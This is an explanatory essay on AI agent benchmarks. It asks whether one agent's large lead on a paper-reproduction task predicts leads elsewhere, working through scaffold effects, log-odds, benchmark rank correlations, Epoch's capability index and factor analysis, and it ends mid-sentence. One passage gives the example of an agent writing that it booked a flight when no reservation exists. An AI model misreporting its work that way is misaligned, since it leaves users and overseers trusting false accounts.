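# Do large gaps between AI agents on one research task predict gaps elsewhere?

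## What can a gap between two agents on one task mean?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can complete jobs with many steps. It reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose what to do next. Companies and outside evaluators compare agents on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Some of these tasks come from research practice, such as reproducing a paper's results or speeding up the code that trains another model. When one lab's agent beats a rival's by a wide margin on such a task, the lab may have the stronger model in general, but the margin could also have other sources. The gap to expect on the next task depends on which source is responsible.

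Suppose two labs each enter an agent on the same open-ended research task, which is to reproduce the main results of a published machine-learning paper. A grading program checks 100 requirements. Agent A meets 65 and agent B meets 45, so the gap is 20 percentage points.

An agent benchmark scores a *system*, which is a model together with one scaffold. The *model* is the trained neural network at a stated reasoning-effort setting, so the same network at low and at high effort counts as two models. The *scaffold*, which many sources call a harness, is the software that gives the model its prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says that evaluating an agent means evaluating "the harness and the model working together". A lab often builds a *native scaffold* for its own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Code and OpenAI with Codex.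 The *evaluation setup* is everything else that can affect the score, including budgets, hardware, task wording and grading.

### One run, from prompt to grade

Before agent A begins an attempt, the evaluator writes the task description, prepares a machine with the paper and its data, and sets limits on time and spending. These are all part of the evaluation setup. The scaffold then assembles the first prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the task description. The model responds with text, which may include a request to run a command. If it does, the scaffold runs the command, may shorten the output, adds it to the record and calls the model again.

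This cycle may repeat hundreds of times. The record eventually outgrows what the model can read at once, and the scaffold has to drop or summarise part of it. If a command fails, the scaffold determines whether to show the model the full error message, show it a short notice or retry the command automatically. The run ends when the model says it has finished, when a stopping rule in the scaffold applies or when the evaluator's budget runs out. Then the grader inspects what is on the machine. Anthropic distinguishes this outcome from the transcript, which is the full record of the attempt. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists in the database.

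Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that a model's score can depend on which company hosts it, because some hosts cut answers short or return errors that count as failures. A weak result for agent B could come from such a fault.

### The score as a sum

One way to organise all this is to write a system's score as a sum:

*score = task baseline + general ability + model–benchmark interaction + scaffold effect + model–scaffold interaction + chance*

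The baseline reflects how hard the task is, and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other because it is the same for A and B. General ability is the model's strength across many kinds of task, if a single such quantity exists. The model–benchmark interaction is the model's advantage on this benchmark beyond what its general ability predicts, for instance because its developer trained it heavily on similar work. The scaffold effect is what a scaffold adds for models on average, and the model–scaffold interaction is what it adds for this model in particular. *Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, calls the average kind of improvement a "rising tide" and contrasts it with scaffold changes that help some models and hurt others. Chance is the variation between repeated attempts by the same system. The sum also assumes that both agents had the same evaluation setup.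 If they did not, the difference in setup is also part of the gap.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted a longer version of this sum to 29,923 agent runs on nine benchmarks, adding terms for individual tasks and for how well each scaffold suits each benchmark. They expect only the general term to carry over to new benchmarks, tasks and scaffolds.

A single gap cannot reveal the parts. It supplies one number, and there are five unknowns. Here are two invented ways of making up A's lead:

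| Part of the gap | Case 1 (points) | Case 2 (points) | Carries over to a different task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 14 | 2 | Yes |
| Model–benchmark interaction | 2 | 8 | Only to closely similar tasks |
| Scaffold effect | 1 | 3 | Only with the same scaffolds, if they suit the new task too |
| Model–scaffold interaction | 1 | 4 | Only with the same pairings, and not reliably |
| Chance | 2 | 3 | No |
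| Total | 20 | 20 | |

Suppose both agents move to an unrelated task of similar difficulty and keep their scaffolds. If the scaffold terms stay the same, the best guess for A's lead is 16 points in the first case and 9 in the second. If both models use a common scaffold instead, the best guesses are 14 and 2 points.

Two studies support the table's caution about the scaffold terms. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse in its native scaffold than in a neutral one on repository tasks but better on programming-contest tasks, although Arjmandi split the tasks this way only after seeing the data. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that the best scaffold changed between benchmarks for four of the five model families it covers.

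Researchers disagree about whether the model–scaffold term is needed. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) left it out, modelling success on coding tasks as model ability plus scaffold ability minus task difficulty. They predicted results for pairings absent from their fitting data nearly as well as a version fitted to all the data. They warn that this simple formula may not keep working as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

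Part of a gap between two agents can be due to chance. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, describes a Shandong University study in which rerunning an unchanged system changed the result on a median of 13% of the 45 hardest coding tasks. *MedicalHarness* (2026) compared models and scaffolds on medical tasks. On planning tasks, where success was rare, run-to-run variation accounted for 40% of the variance and the model for 36%. If A and B each tried to reproduce the paper only once, some of the 20-point gap may disappear on a second try.

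### Order, size and cause

Saying that a gap between agents A and B "generalises" can mean that A also leads B on other tasks, that its lead there is of similar size, or that the lead comes from A's model. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

One agent can stay ahead of another while the size of its lead changes. On an easier task where B meets 90 of 100 requirements, A can lead by at most 10 points. Changing the scaffold can also change the size of the lead. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15 customer-service tasks. Sonnet led under all four scaffolds, by one task under three of them and by three tasks under the fourth. With so few tasks, a difference of two was enough to triple the lead, and the change may be partly luck.

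One agent can lead another by the same amount on every task without having a better model. Suppose A's scaffold checks every result before submitting it, B's does not, and this check is worth 20 points on every task. A buyer choosing between the two products can rely on A's 20-point lead, but the lead would disappear if B's model had the same scaffold. Hardy and colleagues found a similar problem in nine real benchmarks. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly reliable ranking, the rankings of systems had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, while those of the underlying models had a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which product does better without being a good guide to which model is better.

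Conversely, a gap caused entirely by the model may not appear on other kinds of task. A's developer might have trained its model on thousands of paper reproductions, which could give A a lead in reproducing papers but not in other work.

### How large is "large"?

A percentage point probably shouldn't count the same everywhere on the scale, though it has in the sum so far. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 89% to 99% are both 10 points. But the first cuts the failure rate by a fifth, from 50% to 40%, while the second cuts it by ten elevenths, from 11% to 1%.

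Log-odds register this difference. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

| Change in score | Percentage points | Odds before and after | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 89% to 99% | 10 | 8.1 to 99 | 2.50 |

On this scale, the second gain is about six times the first. Hardy and colleagues use log-odds throughout, as do Gundlach and colleagues, who point out that a step from 94% to 95% often reflects a larger gain in capability than a one-point step near 50%.

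Agent A's 65% against B's 45% is a lead of 0.82 in log-odds. If exactly that lead carried over to other tasks, A would score about 95% on an easy task where B scores 90%, and about 11% on a very hard one where B scores 5%. The same advantage would appear as a gap of 20 points on the original task, 5 on the easy one and 6 on the very hard one. Gaps shrink as scores approach 0% or 100%, and two agents that both score 0% or both score 100% may still differ a great deal in ability. A benchmark of middling difficulty for the agents being compared will therefore tend to show the widest gaps, whatever it measures.

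Log-odds can exaggerate small differences near the ends of the scale, and they are infinite for a perfect score. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, going from 50 solved to 51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 98 to 99 adds 0.70, so one lucky run can look like a large improvement.

A deeper objection is that the measured distance between two models depends on the curve used to relate capability to scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of general capability, uses the formula *score = σ(α(C − D))*, where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and *σ* is the S-shaped logistic curve that turns log-odds back into a percentage. When *α* is high, a small difference in capability produces a wide gap in scores. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*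 points out that the logistic curve is itself an assumption. Other curves fit benchmark data about as well, and each implies different distances between the same models, although any curve that only rises keeps the models in the same order. Log-odds are a sensible convention for comparing A's lead across tasks of unequal difficulty, but they don't measure how much better A is.

### Is it the model or the scaffold?

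People who build agents disagree about whether the model or the scaffold, or harness, around it usually matters more. Latent.Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026) calls the two camps "Big Model" and "Big Harness", and notes that each has something to sell. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, describes its scaffold as "the thinnest possible wrapper over the model". Noam Brown of OpenAI points out that engineers once built elaborate software around GPT-4o to make it reason step by step, and that this software often made results worse with later models that could reason unaided. He expects the same to happen with much of today's scaffolding.

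Some of the evidence for this view comes from research work. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran three models in two scaffolds across eight scientific domains. Of the variance their analysis could explain, the models' estimated reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% and the scaffold for 1.5%. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that three models ranked in the same order under three scaffold settings on 36 AI research-and-development tasks. METR, which tests AI systems, reports in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) that these two native scaffolds had no significant advantage over its own general ones.

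Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the opposing case in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They observe that the model receives only the text the scaffold gives it and retains nothing else between steps. They argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but that recovery from a mistake depends on whether the scaffold detects it and reports it back, which can decide the result of a long task. They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 software tasks, and the variance in scores across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models.

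The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to, because a share of variance depends on how much the things being compared differ. Zhang and colleagues chose three models because they were close together on a leaderboard, but their scaffolds ranged from bare to elaborate. They limit their thesis to long tasks and models of comparable strength. Ríos-García and colleagues compared GPT-4o, from 2024, with the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used two simple scaffolds. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) found that model choice mattered more than scaffold choice across 12 models on everyday tasks, but the best three models were only 1.1 points apart, less than the 2.3-point gap between the best and worst scaffold averages. In Hardy and colleagues' pooled data, the odds that models vary more than scaffolds were about even.

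If agent A's model is well ahead of agent B's on most other tests, a 20-point lead on the paper reproduction is roughly what we would expect from the model alone. If the two models usually score within a few points of each other, a 20-point lead is surprising, and the scaffold, specialised training, the evaluation setup and luck all become more plausible explanations.

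## How closely do scores on different benchmarks agree?

If models that lead on one benchmark tend to lead on others, agent A's lead in reproducing a paper is a reason to expect it to lead elsewhere. The simplest way to check this is to take all the models scored on both of two benchmarks and compare their rankings on each.

### Comparing two rankings

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It ignores the scores themselves and uses only each model's place in the two rankings. Here is an invented example with six models:

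| Model | Release year | Benchmark 1 (rank) | Benchmark 2 (rank) | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2023 | 9% (6) | 14% (6) | 0 |
| Q | 2024 | 22% (5) | 31% (5) | 0 |
| R | 2025 | 40% (4) | 52% (4) | 0 |
| S | 2026 | 61% (3) | 78% (1) | 2 |
| T | 2026 | 65% (2) | 74% (2) | 0 |
| U | 2026 | 70% (1) | 71% (3) | 2 |

To calculate ρ, square each difference in rank *d* and add up the squares. With *n* models,

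*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))*

The squares in the table add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0.

If model U scored 95% on the first benchmark instead of 70%, ρ would stay the same. This is useful for benchmark scores, which bunch up near 0% and 100%. But it makes a high rank correlation mostly useful for predicting which of two agents will lead, and much less useful for predicting by how much.

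### Epoch AI's matrix

Epoch AI calculated ρ for every pair of benchmarks in a subset of its Benchmarking Hub, a public database of results. Many models have scores on only a few benchmarks, so Epoch chose the subset so that every pair had at least five models in common. The median ρ was 0.73. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two models picked at random would come in the same order on both benchmarks a little over three times in four.

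Epoch also sorted the benchmarks by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other, to see whether benchmarks of the same kind agree more. The median correlation was 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them, according to the write-up's summary and Epoch AI's newsletter on the same study. The write-up's analysis section swaps the two medians, which must be a mistake, because Epoch also comments that agreement is nearly as high across categories as within them. The summary gives 17 benchmarks, while the analysis section and the newsletter give 15. The lower figure is probably right, though the 17 could come from a later update of the data.

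Scores on a coding benchmark predict how models rank on a maths benchmark almost as well as they predict how models rank on another coding benchmark. However, the correlation for any single pair of benchmarks is imprecise. When two benchmarks have only five models in common, an observed correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.98. The median is more precise because it draws on about a hundred pairs, but many of those pairs share the same models, so they are not independent.

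Agreement was similar in a larger and more uniform dataset. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model in the same harness. The paper compared 96 models that had scores on all twelve benchmarks, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. The mean rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair correlated positively. Four of the benchmarks test paid professional work or multi-step tool use, and these correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another.

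### How the ECI puts models and benchmarks on one scale

Because of this agreement, Epoch AI summarises each model's performance in a single number, the ECI. The ECI is based on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The logistic formula introduced earlier calculates a model's expected score on a benchmark from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty.

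Epoch uses a program to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together come closest to reproducing the observed scores. This works because the models' benchmarks overlap. An old model may have scores only on an easy and a medium benchmark, and a new model only on the same medium benchmark and a hard one, but the medium benchmark lets the program put both models on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, estimates a range of plausible capabilities for each model, and Epoch publishes the average.

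The data determine only relative positions, since adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, according to its *FAQ*.

The same difference in capability can produce a much larger score gap on a benchmark with a steeper slope. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning coding tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises by 20 points on WeirdML (from 39% to 59%) and by 47 points on ARC-AGI (from 25% to 72%).

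Epoch found a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and the benchmarks in its matrix, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. This looks like strong support for a single scale, but each of those benchmarks is also an input to the ECI, so some correlation is guaranteed. A simple average shows how much. If *k* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, each correlates with their average at

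*√((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)*

Four uncorrelated benchmarks would each correlate at 0.5 with their own average, because each is part of that average. For 15 benchmarks that correlate with each other at 0.73, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.86 with the average. Most of the 0.90 correlation therefore follows mathematically from the 0.73 and adds little new evidence.

Comparing the index with a measure outside it is more informative. Ho and colleagues used METR's time horizons, which measure a model's ability by the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line from the index's capability scores to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The capability scores explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks shared enough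 models with METR's data to be included in this comparison. One of them, FrontierMath, explained 97%, more than the index did, but that result used only about ten models, and the researchers put little weight on it.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model, and chose it for simplicity. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may have a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. Factor analysis can test more directly whether one dimension is enough. For agents A and B, the difference in ECI is a reasonable starting estimate of the difference in general ability, but it does not account for anything their developers did to favour one kind of work.

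### Models from different years

The correlations so far can be high even when two benchmarks rank the newest models differently, which matters a lot when comparing two current agents. In the invented table, ρ is 0.77 across all six models but −1 among the three released in 2026, because the second benchmark exactly reverses their order. The overall figure is high only because the older models score lower than the newer ones on both benchmarks.

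Epoch AI estimates that the highest score on its capability scale, the ECI, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Two frontier models released a year apart would therefore differ by about 27 percentage points on WeirdML and 63 on ARC-AGI, if their capabilities lie either side of the benchmarks' difficulty. The two benchmarks would disagree about which model is better only for a very unusual pair. Two models released in the same month might differ by two ECI points, or about 4 percentage points on WeirdML and 10 on ARC-AGI. Specialised training, a better scaffold or luck could easily reverse gaps of that size.

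Epoch AI makes the same point about its own matrix. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark will rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu built another general capability scale and found a rank correlation of 0.88 between it and release date across 757 models. Release date alone therefore predicts a model's place in the full ranking fairly accurately, but it can't separate two models released on the same day.

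Researchers can remove the trend by fitting a line that predicts each benchmark's scores from release date. They then correlate how far the models lie above or below these lines on different benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, maths, coding and science. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing the trend lowered the mean correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71. The true fall was probably larger, because Krakauer also reports 0.82 as the average for a different set of eight benchmarks, and other figures in the paper imply a starting value near 0.87 for these five.

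Model size has a similar effect. Zhu cites work by Kearns on open models, in which removing the part of each score predicted by model size lowered the mean correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

The adjustment removes real progress along with anything spurious in the trend because, as Zhu points out, newer models really are better. The raw correlation is the better one for choosing between a 2024 model and a 2026 model, since the trend is part of the difference between them. If agents A and B came out in the same season, the adjusted correlation is closer to what we need.

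Even after adjusting for date, correlations are 0.5 to 0.7, so a model that is good for its date tends to be good on several benchmarks at once. That would be hard to explain if labs were just trading one skill for another. Krakauer also calculated correlations between four benchmarks within separate periods. The mean was 0.90 for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 for seven models from the following months, and 0.43 for four models released from September 2024 onwards. This could mean that models have become more specialised since reasoning models arrived, but four models are far too few to establish it. The benchmarks were also old by then, and several models were close to the maximum score.

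### Recent models and agentic benchmarks

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared scores on two dissimilar tests. SWE-bench Verified asks an agent to fix real software bugs, while GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. Across 34 models from ten labs, the ordinary correlation between scores was 0.72. It fell to 0.65 in a stricter set of 23 models, with one version per release. Developers reported most of the scores themselves. The releases span June 2024 to March 2026, so the correlations still partly reflect models improving over time.

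In Amin's data, each extra point on SWE-bench went with about half a point on GPQA, and predictions based on this trend typically missed a model's GPQA score by 8.2 points. A 10-point lead on SWE-bench would therefore predict a 5-point lead on GPQA. The uncertainty in the difference between two models is about 8.2 × √2 = 11.6 points, so a model with a 10-point lead on SWE-bench would also lead on GPQA only about 67% of the time. The five best models on SWE-bench were within 1.3 points of one another on that benchmark but spread over 9.1 points on GPQA, so SWE-bench scores were almost no guide to GPQA scores among the top models.

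Evidence is mixed on whether tests of long, tool-using work agree more with one another than with written exams. *AgentHop* (2026) tests agents on answering scientific questions by following citations from paper to paper. Accuracy on this test had a rank correlation of 0.70 with Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, across 15 models, and 0.70 with a test of building software repositories across ten. Its correlation with GPQA Diamond, which requires no tools, was 0.73. The samples are too small to distinguish these three figures. A correlation of 0.70 on 15 models is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9.

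*AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of agentic work with images, does show the expected pattern. Its rank correlation was 0.67 with a general test of visual understanding, 0.59 with GPQA Diamond and 0.44 with questions about charts. Across 12 models, scores on its spatial-planning tasks had a correlation of 0.895 with scores on a separate interactive benchmark of physical tasks. The similarity of the tasks seems to have mattered more here than whether both tests involved agents.

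*APTBench* (2025) is among the more pessimistic studies. It compared older tests of knowledge, maths and short coding problems with four agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Most of the correlations were weak, and most were negative. The negative correlations are hard to reconcile with Zhu's study of 96 models, where every correlation was positive, so they probably don't mean that better general models make worse agents. Strong models often score close to the maximum on the older tests, and this bunching can hide a real relationship.

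Evidence on research-style work is thinner still. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) has agents carry out interpretability research, in which they try to find out what features inside a neural network do. The researchers compared overall scores with Artificial Analysis's general index and found a rank correlation of 0.80, but on only four models:

| Model | General index | Research benchmark |
|---|---|---|
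| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 59.6 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the bottom two models. With only four models, however, two unrelated tests would agree at least this well by chance one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders give a correlation of at least 0.80. The correlations for parts of the benchmark ranged from 0.40 to 1.00.

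Correlations based on only a few models can change greatly when more models are added. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 between two measures of agent safety across seven models, which the researchers first interpreted as a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Another correlation in the paper fell from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on 20.

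### From one gap to another

Correlations between benchmarks are weaker when the models being compared are similar, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Scores on the first benchmark vary less, but the other sources of variation in second-benchmark scores remain, so they account for a larger share of the variation in those scores.

Frontier models are very similar in capability by historical standards. The 17 notable models that Ho and colleagues list have capabilities from 1.40 to 2.65 on the paper's original scale, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The ten best models at the time were within about 0.2 of one another, so their standard deviation could not have been much more than 0.1. That is less than 0.3 times the standard deviation of the longer list, and I use 0.3 as a round figure in the calculation.

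Measure scores on both benchmarks in standard deviations across all models, old and new. If the correlation is *r*, a model's score *y* on the second benchmark is

*y = rx + e*

where *x* is its score on the first benchmark and *e* is everything the first benchmark fails to predict. The variance of *e* is 1 − *r*². Among frontier models, *x* has only *u* times its usual spread, while *e* varies as much as before. The correlation within that group is then

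*r_frontier = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)*

With *r* = 0.73 and *u* = 0.3, this is 0.219 / √(0.467 + 0.048) ≈ 0.31. Scores on two benchmarks may therefore correlate strongly across all language models to date but only weakly among the current leaders.

Now return to agent A, which met 65 requirements to agent B's 45. If frontier models' scores on that task have a standard deviation of about 13 points, A's 20-point lead is a gap of 1.5 frontier standard deviations. On a second benchmark, A's expected lead is 0.305 × 1.5 = 0.46 standard deviations. Each agent's actual score will scatter around its prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.305²) = 0.95, and the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 0.95 × √2 = 1.35. The general formula for the chance that A leads again is

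*P = Φ(rg / √(2(1 − r²)))*

where *g* is the original gap and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a certain point. Here 0.46 / 1.35 = 0.34, and Φ(0.34) is about 63%.

Putting 0.73 into the same formula gives 1.10 / 0.97 = 1.13, and a chance of 87%. This is too high because 0.73 is the correlation across all models, while A's lead of 1.5 standard deviations is measured against frontier models only. Across all models, A's lead is 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 standard deviations, and using 0.73 with that lead gives 63% again.

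The result depends heavily on which correlation really holds at the frontier:

| Correlation among frontier models | Gap of 1 standard deviation | Gap of 1.5 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.305 | 59% | 63% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 73% | 89% |
| 0.73 | 77% | 87% | 99% |

The calculation treats Epoch's rank correlation as an ordinary correlation, which makes little difference if scores follow a bell curve. It also assumes that the relationship is linear, that the scatter is the same for strong and weak models, and that the two agents' errors are independent. Finally, it assumes that frontier models have similar scores on the first benchmark. If they are instead similar in general ability, which both benchmarks measure imperfectly, the correlation falls further, to about 0.20, and A's chance of leading again drops to just under 60%. Using a single task instead of a whole benchmark would lower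 that chance again, because a single task is a noisier measure.

The correlations researchers have measured among recent models are mostly between 0.4 and 0.7, well above 0.31. But those groups usually include smaller or older models alongside the leaders, so the correlations probably overstate the agreement between two flagship models released around the same time. A correlation of 0.7 would put A's chance at 85%, but for two close rivals, 60% to 75% seems more realistic based on the gap alone.

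Results on several other benchmarks would improve the forecast considerably. Zhu predicted models' scores on each of the four work-related benchmarks from their average scores on the other eleven. These averages explained 77% of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of 0.88. That figure also comes from models that differ widely in strength.

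## Is there one general ability behind the scores?

Zhu's predictions worked because models that do well on eleven benchmarks usually do well on the twelfth. One explanation is that all twelve draw on a single general ability. If so, agent A's lead in reproducing a paper comes partly from that ability, and that part of the lead should reappear on other work.

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people, whose scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. He proposed that one hidden quantity, *g* or general intelligence, lies behind all the scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between human tests at 0.45 to 0.50, and the share of variation due to *g* at 40% to 50%. AI benchmarks often correlate more strongly, so researchers have applied Spearman's method, factor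 analysis, to language models, and have found anywhere from one to eight factors.

### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The analyst rescales each column to the same average and spread, so that hard and easy benchmarks count equally, and calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. Factor analysis then looks for a few hidden variables that could have produced those correlations. It assumes that a model's score *x* on a benchmark is

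*x = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + e*

Each *f* is the model's position on one hidden factor. Each *λ*, called a loading, is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor. The last term, *e*, is everything peculiar to this benchmark. A general factor would correspond to the general-ability term in the sum from the first section, and *e* would contain both the model–benchmark interaction and chance.

Nobody can observe the factors directly, but they leave a trace. If there is only one, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. A program therefore searches for the loadings whose products come closest to the correlations in the data. Here is an invented result for four benchmarks:

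| Benchmark | Loading | Variance due to the factor | Variance peculiar to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.9 | 81% | 19% |
| Maths problems | 0.8 | 64% | 36% |
| Bug fixing | 0.8 | 64% | 36% |
| Paper reproduction | 0.7 | 49% | 51% |

The middle column is the square of the loading. Researchers call its average, here 64.5%, the percentage of variance the factor "explains."

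These loadings imply a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 between science questions and maths, and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between bug fixing and paper reproduction. Suppose the actual correlation between bug fixing and paper reproduction is 0.71. The extra 0.15 would suggest a second factor that only those two share, perhaps skill at long jobs with tools. A lead in paper reproduction that came from this factor would extend to bug fixing, but not to science questions.

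The correlations do not determine a unique set of factors. An analyst can rotate the factors without changing how well they fit, much as turning the grid lines on a city map changes every street's coordinates but leaves the map accurate. Most analysts rotate them until each benchmark loads mainly on one factor, because such factors are easier to name. Rotation can also spread one large general factor over several smaller ones. A general factor with a few narrow ones, and a handful of broad factors that correlate with one another, can both describe much the same table.

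### How many factors to keep

Adding factors always improves the fit, so analysts need a rule for when to stop. Most rules use eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each successive dimension of the table accounts for. Each benchmark contributes one unit of variance, so ten benchmarks have ten eigenvalues that add up to 10. Kaiser's rule, the oldest, keeps every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a dimension accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does.

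Kaiser's rule can keep too many factors because random numbers also produce eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, corrects for this. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real one, calculates their eigenvalues, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the random ones in the same position. For 156 models and 10 benchmarks, the largest random eigenvalue is about 1.5. For 60 models and 44 benchmarks, it is a little over 3, and more than a dozen random eigenvalues exceed 1. Kaiser's rule is therefore especially lenient when a table has nearly as many benchmarks as models.

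### Principal components are not quite factors

Some of the studies below use principal component analysis (PCA) instead. PCA finds the weighted average of the benchmarks that captures the most variance, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on. It has no term *e*. Kearns (2025) points out in the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that PCA in effect assumes benchmarks have no errors of their own, such as a confusing prompt format, so these errors end up in the components.

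The difference matters when comparing percentages. If *k* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, a single factor accounts for a share *r* of the variance, but the first principal component accounts for

*(1 + (k − 1)r) / k*

PCA gives higher figures than factor analysis, especially when there are few benchmarks. For five benchmarks that all correlate with each other at 0.73, the common factor explains 73% of the variance and the first principal component explains 78%. For four uncorrelated benchmarks, the common factor explains none of the variance, but the first principal component still explains 25%.

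### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a suite of language tests. The models ranged from GPT-3 (2020) to systems from early 2023. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The Hull method, which weighs fit against simplicity, indicated three factors.

Each factor is named after the tasks with the highest loadings on it. Comprehension accounted for 33% of the variance, and its main tasks were summarising news articles and answering questions about a text. Language modelling, the ability to predict the next word, accounted for 31%, and reasoning accounted for 17%. A test of school maths problems had a loading of 0.96 on reasoning and almost none on the other two factors. Training a model to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning but worse next-word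 prediction, so scores on the factors did not always rise together.

However, the fit was poor, with an error of 0.26 on a measure that social scientists usually want below 0.10. Burnell and colleagues attributed this to the small sample. They also found three factors in a second, Bayesian analysis, but did not conclude that models have exactly three abilities. They warned that the result of any factor analysis depends on the tasks in it.

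Ilić and Gignac studied far more models. They downloaded scores for 3,862 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies in advance which tests should load on which factors and then checks how well the data fit. They drew on a theory of human intelligence to sort 12 tests into reasoning, maths, specialist knowledge, and reading and writing.

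According to Kearns, who reviews the study, the statistical model that fitted well had one general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading combined, instead of the four groups. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and the average loading on it was 0.81. Ilić and Gignac called this factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects anything like intelligence or only what models have learned.

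### One factor, five or eight

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran their own tests instead of collecting published scores. They gave 60 models from 24 families the same 44 tasks (25 classification and 19 text generation) and averaged each score over three wordings of the prompt. They kept eight factors, using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors cover 85% of the variance.

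The eight factors do not match the usual test categories. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but GPQA loaded on a factor for graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA on one for understanding long documents. A maths test shared a factor with a test of whether summaries are faithful, and the researchers named that factor "precision and fidelity" with help from two language models. Maimon and colleagues do not present eight as the only correct number. Kaiser's rule is lenient for a table of this shape, so parallel analysis might well have kept fewer factors.

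The strongest evidence for a single factor comes from newer models and harder tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, took scores for 156 models on 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark loaded heavily on it:

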